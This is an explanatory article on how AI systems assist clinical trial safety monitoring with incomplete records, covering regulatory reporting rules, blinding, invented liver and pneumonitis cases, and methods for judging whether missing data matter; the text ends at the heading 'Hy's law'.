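# AI recommendations for clinical trial safety monitoring when information is incomplete

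## Who monitors safety in a clinical trial, and where AI enters

Some participants in a clinical trial fall ill while it is running. The treatment being tested is sometimes the cause, but often the cause is the disease under study, another medicine or chance. Safety monitoring means noticing these events, assessing them and acting on them in time to protect the other participants. The sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) shares this work with the doctors who see the participants, with independent experts and with government regulators.

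Artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to assist the people who monitor safety in clinical trials. Most of the systems under discussion are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to read and write ordinary prose. Such a model can extract a blood result from a hospital letter. It can also produce a monitoring recommendation, which is a proposed safety action such as continuing as planned, running a test, withholding a dose, pausing enrolment or reporting to a regulator. The quality of the recommendation depends on facts that arrive on different days and that no single party to the trial holds. In many trials, the sponsor deliberately hides one of the most important facts, whether the participant received the drug.

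### Serious, severe, expected, related

An adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence in a trial participant, whether or not the drug caused it. What happens next depends on four separate judgements about the event, which everyday English does not clearly distinguish.

Whether an event is serious depends on what it causes or could lead to. The US definition, in title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 312.32), covers drugs under an investigational new drug application (IND), the filing that lets a sponsor give an unapproved drug to people. According to eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the government's online edition, an event is serious if the investigator or the sponsor considers that it results in death, puts the participant at immediate risk of death, leads to or prolongs a hospital admission, causes lasting or significant incapacity, or results in a birth defect. Other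 events also count if a doctor judges that they endanger the participant and may need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. One example in the regulation is convulsions that do not lead to a hospital admission.

Severity is the intensity of an event, which investigators grade from mild upwards. Expectedness depends on what is listed in the investigator's brochure, where the sponsor compiles what it knows about the drug, not on whether a doctor would be surprised. An event is unexpected if the brochure does not list it, or lists it only in a less specific or less severe form. For example, a brochure that mentions only raised liver enzymes does not cover the death of liver tissue. Even a reaction typical of the drug's class is unexpected until the brochure links it to this particular drug.

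A causality assessment is a structured judgement of how likely the drug is to have caused the event, and doctors have formal scales for making it. Blinding makes this judgement harder. Sponsors blind a trial by keeping participants, investigators or their own staff unaware of who receives which treatment, so that expectations do not bias the results. In a double-blind trial, neither the participant nor the investigator knows which treatment the participant is receiving.

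In a hypothetical example, a man joins a trial of a diabetes drug whose brochure lists vomiting and mild dehydration. He catches a stomach virus from his children and vomits for a day, and a cautious doctor admits him to hospital overnight for fluids. The hospital admission makes the event serious, even though his dehydration is mild, the brochure lists it, and the virus explains it. A migraine that keeps another participant in bed all weekend may be severe without being serious.

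### One event, from the ward to the regulator

US regulation and the Good Clinical Practice guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) shape how a serious adverse event is reported. Regulators and the drug industry agree on common standards through the ICH. The guideline's third revision, E6(R3), took effect in the European Union in July 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released it as final guidance that September (Galio, *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*, 2026). The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) consolidated text, *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), adds a second annex, on wearable devices, home visits and data from ordinary care, which takes effect in the EU on 15 January 2027.

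Suppose a woman in a double-blind trial of an arthritis drug becomes confused and her skin turns yellow. Her husband takes her to the nearest hospital on a Friday night, and the doctors there diagnose acute liver failure. The investigator's brochure for the drug lists raised liver enzymes and nothing more serious.

The ward doctors have more direct information about the patient than anyone else will, including the examination, the blood tests hour by hour, the scan and her family's account of what she has been taking. They decide her emergency treatment, but may not know that she is in a trial. Under ICH E6(R3), the investigator, who is responsible for the trial at a given site, should inform a participant's regular physician if she agrees, but this does not ensure that an emergency team treating her on a Friday night will know.

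The investigator learns of the admission on Monday morning, when the husband calls to cancel a visit. Section 312.64 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires an investigator to tell the sponsor immediately of any serious adverse event, whether or not it looks drug-related and even if the brochure lists it. The report must include a view on whether the drug caused the event. In 2021 draft guidance, the FDA interpreted "immediately" as generally no more than one calendar day, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The FDA described its changes to the final version as editorial in the Federal Register (2025), so the one-day reading presumably stands. The day starts when the investigator learns of the event, which in this case was more than two days after the admission.

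Investigators are responsible for trial-related medical decisions. They can stop the drug for one of their own participants and, in an emergency, break the blind for that participant alone. They may also depart from the protocol, the trial's written plan, to remove an immediate hazard. But they learn about events at other sites only through the alerts that the sponsor circulates.

By Monday evening the sponsor's safety staff have opened a case in their database. The first report may contain little more than a participant code, a diagnosis, the date of the last dose and a ticked box for "related". The medical monitor is the physician who reviews participants' safety for the sponsor. The monitor reads the report alongside whatever data the trial database already contains, normally without knowing which treatment the participant received. The monitor can question the site, suggest further tests,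 advise withholding the drug, or argue within the company for pausing enrolment.

The sponsor then has to decide whether the case needs an expedited report. Under 21 CFR 312.32 it must report any suspected adverse reaction that is both serious and unexpected. "Suspected" means that there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused the event, and the regulation defines that phrase as evidence to suggest a causal relationship. What counts as evidence depends on the kind of event:

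- One case can be enough when the event is uncommon and has a strong known association with drugs. Liver injury is among the examples.
- One or more cases can be enough when the event is not commonly associated with drugs but is otherwise rare in the people taking this one, such as a ruptured tendon.
- For events that the trial population often suffers anyway, the sponsor needs an aggregate analysis in which they occur more often in the drug group than in a control group. A single case cannot settle the matter, however complete its file.

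The woman's liver failure qualifies on its own. Because it is unexpected and life-threatening, the sponsor must notify the FDA within 7 calendar days of first receiving the information, so by the following Monday, whether or not the hospital has sent its records. For a serious and unexpected reaction that is not life-threatening, the limit is 15 calendar days. eCFR counts these from the day the sponsor determines that the case qualifies, so a sponsor still waiting for records could tell itself that it has not determined anything yet. FDA's plain-language summary, *IND Application Reporting*, counts the 15 days from first receipt, which is the safer reading to follow.

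The sponsor must send the 15-day report to the FDA and every participating investigator, and must include an analysis of earlier reports of similar reactions. It must send later information as soon as it is available. If an investigation shows that an event first judged not reportable is reportable after all, a new 15-day period begins. Sponsors have one less reason to delay because submitting a report does not amount to admitting that the drug caused harm.

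Some trials are designed to count deaths or other events as study endpoints. Sponsors ordinarily report these events as the protocol specifies, without an expedited report, unless there is evidence that the drug caused the particular event, as with a death from anaphylaxis. Whether a death needs an expedited report can therefore depend on whether the protocol makes death an endpoint.

Whose causality judgement counts can also depend on the country. *The Sponsor's Responsibilities in IND Safety Reporting*, by the consultancy Prometrika, explains that in the United States the sponsor makes the final judgement for expedited reporting, whereas an older ICH guideline, E2A, accepts either the sponsor's or the investigator's. Clinical Trials Toolkit's *Adverse Event Reporting*, a British flowchart for open-label trials (those without blinding), lets the sponsor upgrade the investigator's assessment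 but not downgrade it. If the arthritis investigator ticks "related" and the sponsor disagrees, one regulator may receive an expedited report that another does not.

The data monitoring committee, an independent group, comes to the case later. It reviews accumulating results, usually by treatment arm, and advises the sponsor to continue, modify or stop the trial. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* reports the FDA's observation that the committee is generally the only group with access to both unblinded safety and unblinded efficacy data. It can learn that four of the five participants with liver trouble were taking the drug. But it meets at intervals, and many trials have no committee. Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) identifies only one US rule that requires one, for emergency research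 without the usual consent.

The FDA relies largely on what the sponsor submits. It can request more data, which the sponsor must supply within 15 calendar days, and it can impose a clinical hold, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines as an order to delay a proposed study or suspend an ongoing one. Under eCFR's *Review of ongoing investigations*, a sponsor that finds its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk must end the studies concerned within 5 working days of deciding that they should end. It must also notify the FDA, the ethics boards and every investigator who has ever taken part.

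### The sponsor's continuing duties

Beyond expedited reporting, the sponsor is responsible under ICH E6(R3) for evaluating the drug's safety throughout the trial. It should pool the relevant safety information and review it in good time for anything new that might affect a participant's willingness to stay, the conduct of the trial or the ethics committee's approval. It should keep the investigator's brochure up to date, and it uses a defined list in the brochure, the reference safety information, to judge whether an adverse reaction is expected. When an immediate hazard appears, the sponsor should act promptly, find the cause and consider amending the protocol. It should also have medical staff readily available to advise on trial-related questions.

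Pooling safety data conflicts with blinding, because a sponsor can hardly tell whether liver injuries cluster in the drug group without learning who is in that group. According to the Federal Register, the FDA's final guidance for sponsors, published in December 2025, revised the recommended approaches to aggregate analysis to reduce the need for unblinding. Similarly, ICH E6(R3) allows a sponsor to unblind one participant for a report to a regulator, provided that the sponsor has a mechanism to protect the blind for the rest of the trial.

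Sponsors often contract out much of this work. EMA's text allows this but leaves ultimate responsibility with the sponsor, including oversight of any work the contractor subcontracts. A sponsor that buys an AI service for case review keeps the same responsibility.

### Why the records are scattered

Ten days after the admission, the facts about the woman's liver are spread across at least five places. The trial database holds what site staff typed into the case report form, the structured record of her scheduled visits. The safety database holds the serious adverse event report and its follow-ups. A central laboratory has the enzyme results from her last trial visit, and the hospital's own laboratory has the results from the ward. The hospital notes show that a dentist had given her an antibiotic that can itself injure the liver, but nobody has yet sent this information to the sponsor. A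 list of unanswered queries includes the sponsor's question to the site about what other medicines she was taking.

Some information is missing because autopsy findings and test results take time and busy sites answer queries when they can. But many of the gaps are deliberate, for good reasons. Under ICH E6(R3), sites identify participants to the sponsor by code, and only the site can trace a code to a name, so the sponsor cannot simply call the hospital and ask about a participant. The sponsor should not change data the investigator entered unless the change is justified and the investigator agreed to it in advance, so a suspicious blank leads to a query instead of a correction. The sponsor's monitors can inspect source records (the original notes and results) on site or through secure read-only access, but the guideline allows them to check a sample rather than every record. The protocol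 may also keep certain results from the investigator if they would reveal which treatment a participant is receiving.

The two databases can also contain conflicting information. EMA lists documentation of "SAE reconciliation", in which staff compare serious adverse events across systems before the final analysis, among the records that sponsors should keep. Until staff have done this, an admission date or a diagnosis may differ between the two databases, and software connected to only one of them will not detect the conflict.

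Trials that draw on ordinary care spread the records even more widely. The new annex to ICH E6(R3) covers safety information from home nurses, remote visits and wearable sensors, which must reach the investigator in a usable form. It also warns that data can go missing when a participant moves to a different healthcare system or takes an extra therapy that the electronic health record does not capture.

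### What AI systems do with these records

"AI safety review" can mean extraction, summarization, prediction or recommendation. In the arthritis case, extraction means finding a fact that someone has already recorded, such as the date the woman's skin turned yellow. Summarization means condensing her file into a case narrative, the short prose history that accompanies a serious adverse event report. Prediction means inferring something the file doesn't state, such as that the drug probably caused her jaundice or that the case is likely to need an expedited report. Recommendation means proposing an action, such as withholding the drug from her or testing the livers of everyone else in the trial. A reviewer can check an extracted date against the page it came from, but no single page can confirm a recommendation, which depends on the protocol, the other cases and the treatment code as well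 as her notes.

There is little evidence about which AI tools are in routine use, and what exists concerns the simpler tasks. In January 2026 the Duke Clinical Research Institute, an academic trials centre, gathered experts from universities, health systems, regulators, sponsors and technology firms to discuss AI in late-stage trials and in studies of marketed drugs. Its account of the meeting, *AI in Clinical Development*, describes gains in operational efficiency as successful "but not at scale". The examples include language models that screen health records for eligible patients, software agents that coordinate routine workflows, the drafting and summarizing of documents, and the adjudication of selected endpoints (deciding whether a reported event meets the trial's definition). The group also thought AI could make a first pass over data from wearables, which already exceed what people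 can review, to pick up early safety signals. The account gives the informed opinion of people in the field and doesn't measure how often any tool was right. *Large language models in clinical trials*, a 2025 review in the journal *BMC Medicine*, is more tentative and presents patient matching and data extraction as "promising potential".

Trial monitors were flagging unusual sites before language models existed. ICH E6(R3) describes centralised monitoring, in which the medical monitor, data scientists and statisticians examine accumulated data for outliers, gaps and an unexpected lack of variability. Ordinary statistics can identify a site that reports no adverse events in forty participants when neighbouring sites report two per person. Such a site warrants a telephone call.

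| Use | Kind of task | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding adverse events in clinical notes | Extracting | Record screening is in use for recruitment; its extension to adverse events is mostly a proposal |
| Drafting case narratives | Summarizing | Document drafting in general is in use on a small scale; vendors sell narrative tools |
| Triage of incoming reports | Predicting | Sold and proposed; the Duke group lists workflow routing as a low-risk use |
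| Suggesting causality | Predicting | Sold and proposed; not among the working uses the Duke group listed |
| Flagging unusual sites | Predicting | Centralised data analytics are part of the ICH standard; AI versions are an extension |
| Proposing a safety action | Recommending | Not among the working uses the Duke group listed |

The Duke Clinical Research Institute group sorted uses by risk. It put drafting and summarizing in the lowest tier, where light checks are enough, and reserved rigorous clinical validation for systems that directly affect endpoints, causal inference or decisions about patients. Light checks are sensible for meeting minutes but less so for case narratives. If a draft narrative leaves out an antibiotic prescribed by the patient's dentist, the medical monitor may blame the trial drug for a liver injury that the antibiotic could have caused. If the draft ends with "consistent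 with drug-induced liver injury", it contains a prediction that nobody requested. The group also judged that people cannot review every AI output at scale, and that data availability and quality limit these tools more than the algorithms do.

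## What information a sound recommendation needs

The context of a monitoring recommendation is all the information that could change which action is right, whether or not the AI system received it. It has five layers. Different people hold these layers, and the layers go missing for different reasons.

| Layer | What it contains | Where it usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Timing, dose, severity, test results, course since onset | Site notes, hospital records, the serious adverse event report |
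| Participant | Medical history, other drugs, values before treatment | Case report form, the site's source records, other hospitals |
| Trial | Protocol rules, treatment arm, similar events at other sites | Protocol, safety database, randomization system |
| Drug programme | Animal findings, other trials, related drugs, the investigator's brochure | The sponsor's files and the published literature |
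| State of the data | Data cut-off (the date after which an analysis leaves events out), open queries, unverified entries | Query lists, change logs, reconciliation records |

An adverse event is hard to interpret without information about the participant. A liver enzyme at twice the upper limit of normal is much more alarming in someone whose result was normal a month ago than in someone who has had the same value for years. But baseline values are often missing. Serra, Benegas and colleagues (2025), in *Checkpoint Inhibitor Pneumonitis*, note that a fall in lung function from baseline can help doctors recognize drug-related lung inflammation early. Patients whose cancer began outside the lung are less likely to have an earlier test for comparison.

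The protocol may set a fixed rule for something that would otherwise be a matter of medical judgement. A patient's treatment arm and similar events elsewhere help determine whether the drug caused an adverse event. Knowledge about the drug itself comes from the wider programme. Under EMA's text of ICH E6(R3), the investigator's brochure is the basis of safety assessment in a trial, but it covers only what was known at its last update. A system working from last year's edition would miss lung inflammation seen this spring in another trial of the same drug, or in monkeys given a related antibody.

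The state of the data is easy to overlook because it concerns the records rather than the patient. An empty field for other medicines can mean that the participant takes none, that nobody asked, or that the site has not yet answered a query. Under ICH E6(R3), data should carry metadata, such as the time of entry and a log of later changes, but exporting the data to a spreadsheet can easily remove this information. The guideline also allows sponsors to prepare data differently for different analyses, so a table for an interim safety review may contain entries that staff will correct before the final analysis.

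The *AI Workgroup Meeting 4 Summary* (2025) from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a US public-private partnership, describes machine-learning tools that compare adverse events, medicines and medical histories and flag discrepancies for a person to resolve. One such discrepancy would be a course of steroids with no recorded illness to explain it.

### A breathless participant

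In an invented case, a 63-year-old man with lung cancer is in a double-blind trial. Every participant receives an approved immune checkpoint inhibitor, a drug that removes a natural brake on immune cells so that they attack the tumour. Half also receive an experimental antibody, and the other half a placebo.

In week 11 he becomes short of breath. On Monday the site sends a note recording four days of cough and breathlessness, a slight fever, a slightly low oxygen level that needs no treatment, and new patchy shadows in the lower lobes of both lungs on a CT scan. The doctor has added "probable chest infection". The patient's next infusions are due on Thursday. An AI system that receives only this note recommends antibiotics and giving the infusions as planned.

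The antibiotics are reasonable, but the dosing is not. Checkpoint inhibitors can turn immune cells against healthy lung tissue and cause pneumonitis, an inflammation that looks much like an infection. The American Society of Clinical Oncology guideline *Management of Immune-Related Adverse Events* (Schneider, Naidoo and colleagues, 2021) notes that no symptom or scan finding is unique to pneumonitis. It gives a median onset of 34 weeks, with a range from 1.5 to 127, whereas Serra and colleagues put the average at one to two months. Onset at week 11 is plausible under both estimates.

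Schneider and colleagues grade pneumonitis by its symptoms and by how much of the lung it affects. Grade 1 causes no symptoms, and the shadows are confined to one lobe or less than a quarter of the lung. The doctor may continue the drug under close watch. Grade 2 causes symptoms, and the doctor should hold the drug. A patient who needs oxygen has at least grade 3 and should stop the drug permanently. If the breathless man has pneumonitis, he has grade 2. The note contained enough information to justify postponing Thursday's infusions while his doctors looked for the cause, so the system's mistake was partly in its medical reasoning.

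Other advice is no more lenient. *Advances in the mechanisms, imaging characteristics and management strategies*, a review that uses the grades of another US body, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, advises pausing the drug even at grade 1. The ASCO guideline, by Schneider and colleagues, is five years old, but a directory of guidelines still listed it at the entry's last review in May 2026.

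On Monday afternoon the system receives one more fact, that the man had chest radiotherapy 20 months ago. Radiation can also inflame the lung, and the inflammation can come back. Serra and colleagues define a relapse as new scan findings more than six months after conventional radiotherapy. Doctors have reported relapses up to five years later, and checkpoint inhibitors may trigger them. The recommendation should now include obtaining the radiotherapy plan and having a radiologist compare it with the scan.

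In *Risk stratification for immune-related pneumonitis in esophageal cancer*, reviewers accepted an immune-related diagnosis in patients with earlier chest radiotherapy only if the abnormalities extended beyond the radiation field or the radiation dose could not fully explain them. The man's radiotherapy plan shows a field over the upper right lung, but his shadows are in the lower lobes of both lungs, so old radiation damage is an unlikely explanation. It is less clear whether the radiotherapy made pneumonitis more likely. Serra and colleagues found studies that count it as a risk factor, while Schneider and colleagues cite evidence of no significant difference.

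By Wednesday evening, cultures of his sputum and blood have grown nothing. This makes a bacterial infection less likely and pneumonitis more likely, so the recommended treatment changes from antibiotics alone to steroids. For grade 2, Schneider and colleagues recommend 1 to 2 mg of prednisone per kilogram a day, which is 70 to 140 mg for a 70 kg man, and reducing the dose gradually over four to six weeks. They advise doctors to consider antibiotics if infection remains possible, and also to consider bronchoscopy, in which a doctor passes a thin camera into the airways and can wash out cells for testing. If he is no better after 48 to 72 hours, his doctors should treat the pneumonitis as grade 3, which would end his treatment with the checkpoint inhibitor.

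A negative bacterial culture doesn't rule out infection, because routine cultures don't detect viruses and can miss bacteria once a patient has started antibiotics. If the site started antibiotics on Monday on the AI system's advice and collected the sputum on Tuesday, a negative result is weaker evidence against infection than one from sputum collected before treatment. The system can allow for this only if it has the times of the first dose and the sputum collection.

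Infection and pneumonitis can also occur together. According to *Critical complications in cancer patients admitted to the ICU*, a single process rarely explains respiratory failure after immunotherapy. High-dose steroids weaken a patient's defences against infection, but *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor-Related Pneumonitis in Renal Cell Carcinoma* associates delayed treatment of pneumonitis with worse outcomes, so waiting for certainty also carries risk. Even recovery on steroids would not confirm pneumonitis. *Risk factors and nomogram prediction model for checkpoint inhibitor-related pneumonitis*, a study of patients with advanced lung cancer, counted recovery on steroids as supporting evidence but did not require it for the diagnosis.

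A sound recommendation also needs the protocol. In this invented trial, investigators must withhold both infusions from any participant who has symptoms and new lung shadows, and may restart only when the scan is clear. This rule leaves no room for judgement about Thursday's dosing. If the system had had the protocol on Monday, it could have settled whether to dose on Thursday without waiting for the radiotherapy plan or the cultures.

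Whether the patient can restart the drug in a month also depends on the protocol. Under the ASCO guideline, doctors hold the drug until the patient has improved to grade 1, which allows for a small remaining shadow on the scan. In Serra and colleagues' stricter summary of the same guideline, doctors wait until both the symptoms and the scan abnormalities have gone. An AI system could retrieve either version and recommend a restart date just as fluently, but in this trial the protocol's rule applies.

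Finally, the medical monitor searches the safety database and finds two participants at other sites with breathlessness and new lung shadows. A search for "pneumonitis" alone would have missed both, because one site had recorded "pneumonia" and the other "interstitial lung disease". These cases don't change the man's treatment, but they do change what the trial should do. The monitor should ask both sites for scans and culture results, warn investigators that an apparent chest infection may be pneumonitis, and ask the data monitoring committee to review the cases by treatment arm.

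On their own, the two extra cases do not justify pausing enrolment. Schneider and colleagues report pneumonitis in about 3% of patients on one checkpoint inhibitor and 10% of those on a combination. At a rate of 3%, a trial of 200 people would have about six cases even if the experimental antibody were harmless. The expected number could be higher, since Serra and colleagues report rates of 3–5% in early trials but up to 13–19% in studies of ordinary practice. Whether three cases are too many depends on how many people in each arm have been treated and for how long, and a blinded medical monitor cannot see those figures.

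### Information that sponsors withhold on purpose

The main item sponsors withhold is the treatment code. A medical monitor who knew the man was receiving the experimental antibody might press the site for a bronchoscopy, but accept "chest infection" without question for a participant on placebo. The antibody arm would then have more recorded pneumonitis, partly because people had looked harder for it there.

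*The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement*, a reporting standard for trials whose design can change as results accumulate, warns that leaked interim results can alter how participants are cared for and how harms are reported. Leaks have severely compromised some trials. The statement cites two surveys of adaptive trials, in which 52 of 68 and 151 of 251 trials did not disclose how they had tried to prevent this kind of bias.

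Sponsor staff who deal with sites need particular care, because they can reveal a suspicion just by asking a site a question. Under ICH E6(R3), sponsor staff and contractors who interact with site staff, directly or indirectly, should not have unblinding information unless the trial's design justifies it. The guideline also addresses blinding in the design of computer systems, user accounts and data transfers. If someone learns a treatment assignment by accident, the sponsor should document the unblinding and assess its effect on the results. An AI service that drafts queries to sites plausibly falls under the same restriction as the staff who send them.

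Data monitoring committees sometimes keep interim results even from regulators. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* describes several occasions during that trial of COVID-19 treatments when the UK medicines regulator asked the committee to either suspend recruitment or provide unblinded mortality data. The committee kept to its principle of not disclosing such analyses, and argued that even partial access might lead to treatment arms being closed too early. Because RECOVERY was an open trial, the committee was protecting the interim comparison between treatments. An AI system could reveal that comparison as well as an individual's treatment.

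The most obvious leak would be a sentence in a case narrative that names the experimental antibody, but software can search for such sentences. It is harder to stop the recommendations themselves from revealing the treatment arms. If a system with full access tends to suggest bronchoscopy for breathless participants on the antibody and antibiotics for those on placebo, a monitor who reads twenty of its recommendations may work out who is receiving what, even if each one looks reasonable by itself.

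Ordinary laboratory results can reveal a patient's treatment even after the treatment codes are removed from the system's input. Hydroxyurea, a drug for sickle cell disease, predictably enlarges red blood cells and lowers white cell counts. Tocilizumab, an anti-inflammatory antibody, quickly normalizes two blood markers of inflammation, the erythrocyte sedimentation rate (ESR) and C-reactive protein (CRP). A language model trained on medical literature could infer the treatment from a few rows of blood results, even if nobody asked it to. The evidence for this risk comes from the precautions that trials take with human readers, not from tests of AI systems.

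Those precautions take several forms:

- In *Prospective identification of variables as outcomes for treatment (PIVOT)*, a hydroxyurea trial, investigators agree not to look at routine blood counts. Another clinician checks them for toxicity and advises the study pharmacist on dosing.
- *Design of the Tocilizumab in Giant Cell Arteritis Trial* assigns the inflammation markers, blood counts and liver enzymes to a safety assessor who is independent of the investigator and decides whether the dose should change.
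- *Efficacy and safety of pegzilarginase in arginase 1 deficiency (PEACE)*, a trial of a drug for a rare metabolic disease, kept arginine results from investigators until every participant had finished the blinded period. An unblinded pharmacist at each site, with an unblinded physician where necessary, managed the doses.
- In *A randomised study of rituximab and belimumab sequential therapy*, the laboratory measures one telltale protein only at the end of the trial, while the members of the safety board see unblinded data throughout.

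### Separate blinded and unblinded systems

A sponsor could divide AI systems in the same way. One system would serve the medical monitor and would receive site notes, histories, the protocol and the pooled events, but no treatment codes or results that could reveal them. The other would serve the data monitoring committee, or a separate safety group, and could compare the arms. Statisticians have long divided their work in a similar way. *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials* describes a model from a 2001 FDA draft guidance in which the statisticians who prepare interim analyses for the committee are separate from those who work on the study.

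Separating the blinded and unblinded systems protects the credibility of the trial's final results, including its estimate of harms, but it creates more work. ICH E6(R3) expects sponsors to validate computer systems before use, including the configuration for a particular protocol and the interfaces between systems, so a sponsor with two systems has more to validate. Someone without a blinded role must be available to read each result that could reveal a patient's treatment, because a dangerously low white cell count cannot wait for the committee's next meeting. The blinded system will also give weaker advice on whether the drug is causing a pattern of events.

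Messages between the two sides also need control. If the unblinded reviewers suddenly ask the medical monitor to recheck every chest scan, the monitor can infer that the arms differ. A standard schedule of questions, followed whether or not the data look worrying, would reveal less.

The FDA has dealt with a version of this problem among human reviewers. In older slides, it recommended regular unblinded comparisons of serious adverse event rates across treatment groups. Its 2015 draft guidance proposed planned unblinding and a safety assessment committee. Later FDA slides list difficulties people raised, including overlapping responsibilities and the risk of disclosure from repeated unblinding.

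The 2021 draft was more flexible. According to *Updated FDA Guidance on Sponsor Responsibilities for IND Safety Assessments*, a note from the law firm Paul Hastings, it let sponsors use their own staff, a data monitoring committee or both, although this would be a new role for most committees. The final guidance of December 2025 reduced the need for unblinding, so a sponsor that gave one AI system continuous access to treatment codes would be moving in the opposite direction.

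A sponsor that uses two systems should record what data each can access. Prometrika's *Final FDA Guidance Documents on Safety Reporting* highlights the recommendation that sponsors prepare a safety surveillance plan for each drug, with scheduled and documented reviews. That plan seems a sensible place to note which system receives the laboratory results and who reads its output.

### When more context makes advice worse

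In a trial, giving an AI system all the available information, as the breathlessness case might suggest, can break the blind. It can also make recommendations worse, because neither doctors nor AI systems can be relied on to give every fact its proper weight. For an ideal reasoner, receiving everything would be nearly right, since information that can be obtained without any drawback and is weighed properly cannot make decisions worse on average.

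The designers of the tocilizumab trial faced this question with ESR and CRP. Their participants had giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries, and many doctors use these markers to judge whether the disease is active. The designers accepted that the markers can help, for example in distinguishing ordinary muscle and joint pain from a flare. But they noted that the markers also produce false positives and false negatives, and that doctors who rely on them too heavily may give patients too much steroid. This argument rests on clinical experience rather than measured results, but it meant that hiding the markers had a possible medical benefit as well as a drawback.

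CRP would also be of little use in the breathless man's case. Serra and colleagues report that CRP rises in pneumonitis but cannot reliably distinguish pneumonitis from infection. An AI system given a high CRP value alongside the site's assessment of "probable chest infection" might still treat the value as confirming infection.

A partial fact can also do more harm than a missing one. If a system knows that the man had earlier chest radiotherapy but not where the field was, it could attribute the shadows to the radiotherapy instead of the drug and use that to justify Thursday's dosing. Knowing the treatment arm could mislead it in a similar way. If the system learned that the man was on placebo, it might dismiss drug-related pneumonitis, even though he receives the approved checkpoint inhibitor like everyone else in the trial.

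His doctors do not need the treatment code this week, because whichever arm he is in, they should withhold both infusions, treat him for pneumonitis and keep looking for infection. The code matters for deciding whether to pause enrolment, and the data monitoring committee can already see it. Each system should receive the information that could change the decision it supports, in enough detail to interpret it, rather than simply more context. Even if the investigator had to break the blind for him in an emergency, the AI system would not need the code.

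## When a missing item makes a recommendation unsafe

A medical monitor and an AI system are reviewing the same liver results from a trial participant. The results show a high level of ALT, an enzyme that leaks out of injured liver cells, but have no value for bilirubin, the yellow pigment that a healthy liver clears from the blood. Whether the AI's recommendation is safe to follow depends on why the bilirubin value is missing and whether any possible value would change the right action.

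### Why a field is empty

If the site never measured bilirubin, someone has to take blood soon, because next week's sample cannot show today's level. FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), guidance for trials of drugs not yet approved, warns that liver enzymes can rise and fall quickly. A site that waits a week or two to retest may wrongly conclude that the first result was spurious. A participant who lives far away can have the test at a local laboratory if the site records that laboratory's normal range and the investigators get the result immediately. Sites also miss facts because nobody asks for them. Participants may not mention herbal products or acetaminophen (paracetamol) unless asked specifically, and they may not disclose medicines that the trial forbids.

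If the laboratory has measured the bilirubin but nobody has entered the result, the monitor needs to phone for the result and set a time to look again. Until then, the AI system should mark its recommendation as provisional.

The result may also be in another system, such as the records of a hospital the participant visited over the weekend. The sponsor then has to ask the site to obtain them. The FDA wants sites to add unscheduled test results to the case report form and the trial database, which saves the next reader from repeating the search. It also recommends looking for enzyme values from before the study, since they may reveal long-standing liver disease.

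A sponsor may withhold bilirubin results to keep a trial blinded. The HIV drug atazanavir, for example, interferes with the way the liver processes bilirubin, so the level can rise without any liver injury. In a blinded trial of such a drug, a high value could reveal which patients are receiving it. The monitor should not seek the value and should refer the question to an unblinded physician.

Finally, the value may already be in the file, in a scanned letter or in the narrative, where the monitor or the AI system overlooked it. In that case, a second search of the documents would find it without the day's delay of a query to the site.

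Standard data formats let the sender record some of these reasons. The FDA's edition of E2B(R3), the ICH format for electronic case safety reports, has separate codes for information that nobody asked for, that someone asked for without success, and that the sender has masked. A reader can infer nothing from the default code, "no information". The code for masked information needs care because it reveals that the information exists. HL7's *ValueSet data-absent-reason* (2025), part of a widely used standard for exchanging health records, adds codes for a value that should arrive later, a test that nobody performed, a question the patient declined to answer, and a value that appears only in the narrative text.

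These codes help only if someone fills them in and the export keeps them. In E2B(R3), a sender can omit a blank optional field from the message. An AI system reading that message would have no sign that the field existed.

### Not recorded, absent and unknowable

In the medical history section of an E2B(R3) report, the sender writes "None" if the participant has no relevant history and uses the code for "unknown" if nobody has documented the history. The FDA warns against confusing the two. "None" is evidence against earlier liver disease, so an AI system that reads "unknown" as "None" would mistake missing information for evidence that the participant never had it.

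A system that reads a blank as "none" is imputing, which means filling a gap with an assumed value. Imputation can be reasonable when the system states its assumption. If it writes "assuming no earlier liver disease, the trial drug is the leading suspect", the monitor can challenge that assumption. If it writes only "the trial drug is the leading suspect", the monitor may not notice that it assumed anything. Even a recorded "None" can be wrong, because a participant can have chronic hepatitis C for years without knowing it.

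Some uncertainty would remain even if every field were filled in. Liver injuries caused by drugs can resemble almost any known liver disease, and according to the FDA no finding, even from a biopsy, makes the diagnosis certain. Most people adapt to a drug that mildly injures the liver, some while still taking it, but in 2009 the FDA knew of no genetic or other characteristic that reliably identified the few whose livers would fail.

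"More information needed" is useful advice only if the system identifies a result that would change its recommendation and that somebody can obtain. Otherwise the monitor has to decide under uncertainty, and more queries only delay the decision.

### Checking whether a gap matters

A conclusion is determinable if it stays the same whatever the missing information turns out to be. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, a test of how language models handle incomplete cases, give a formula for clinical scores, which add up points and compare the total with a threshold, T. To use it, work out two totals:

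- S_min is the points already known plus the fewest points each missing item could add.
- S_max is the points already known plus the most points each missing item could add.

If S_min ≥ T, the patient reaches the threshold whatever the missing results are. If S_max < T, the patient cannot reach it. If S_min < T ≤ S_max, whether the patient reaches it depends on the missing results.

One of their cases uses the Apgar score, which rates a newborn baby on five items worth 0 to 2 points each. A total of 7 or more is normal. The baby has 7 points from four items, and nobody has described its muscle tone, the fifth item. The total must be between 7 and 9, so it is normal whatever the muscle tone. If the four known items had added up to 6, the total would have been between 6 and 8, and whether it was normal would have depended on muscle tone.

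The formula assumes that the known entries are correct. It has no way of detecting a mistyped heart rate.

The same reasoning works for the many safety rules that are not sums. The check is to fill in the missing items with every permissible value and see whether the answer changes. When a rule requires several conditions, the answer is "no" if any one of them fails, even if others are unknown, but it is "yes" only if all of them are known to be met.

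### Hy's law

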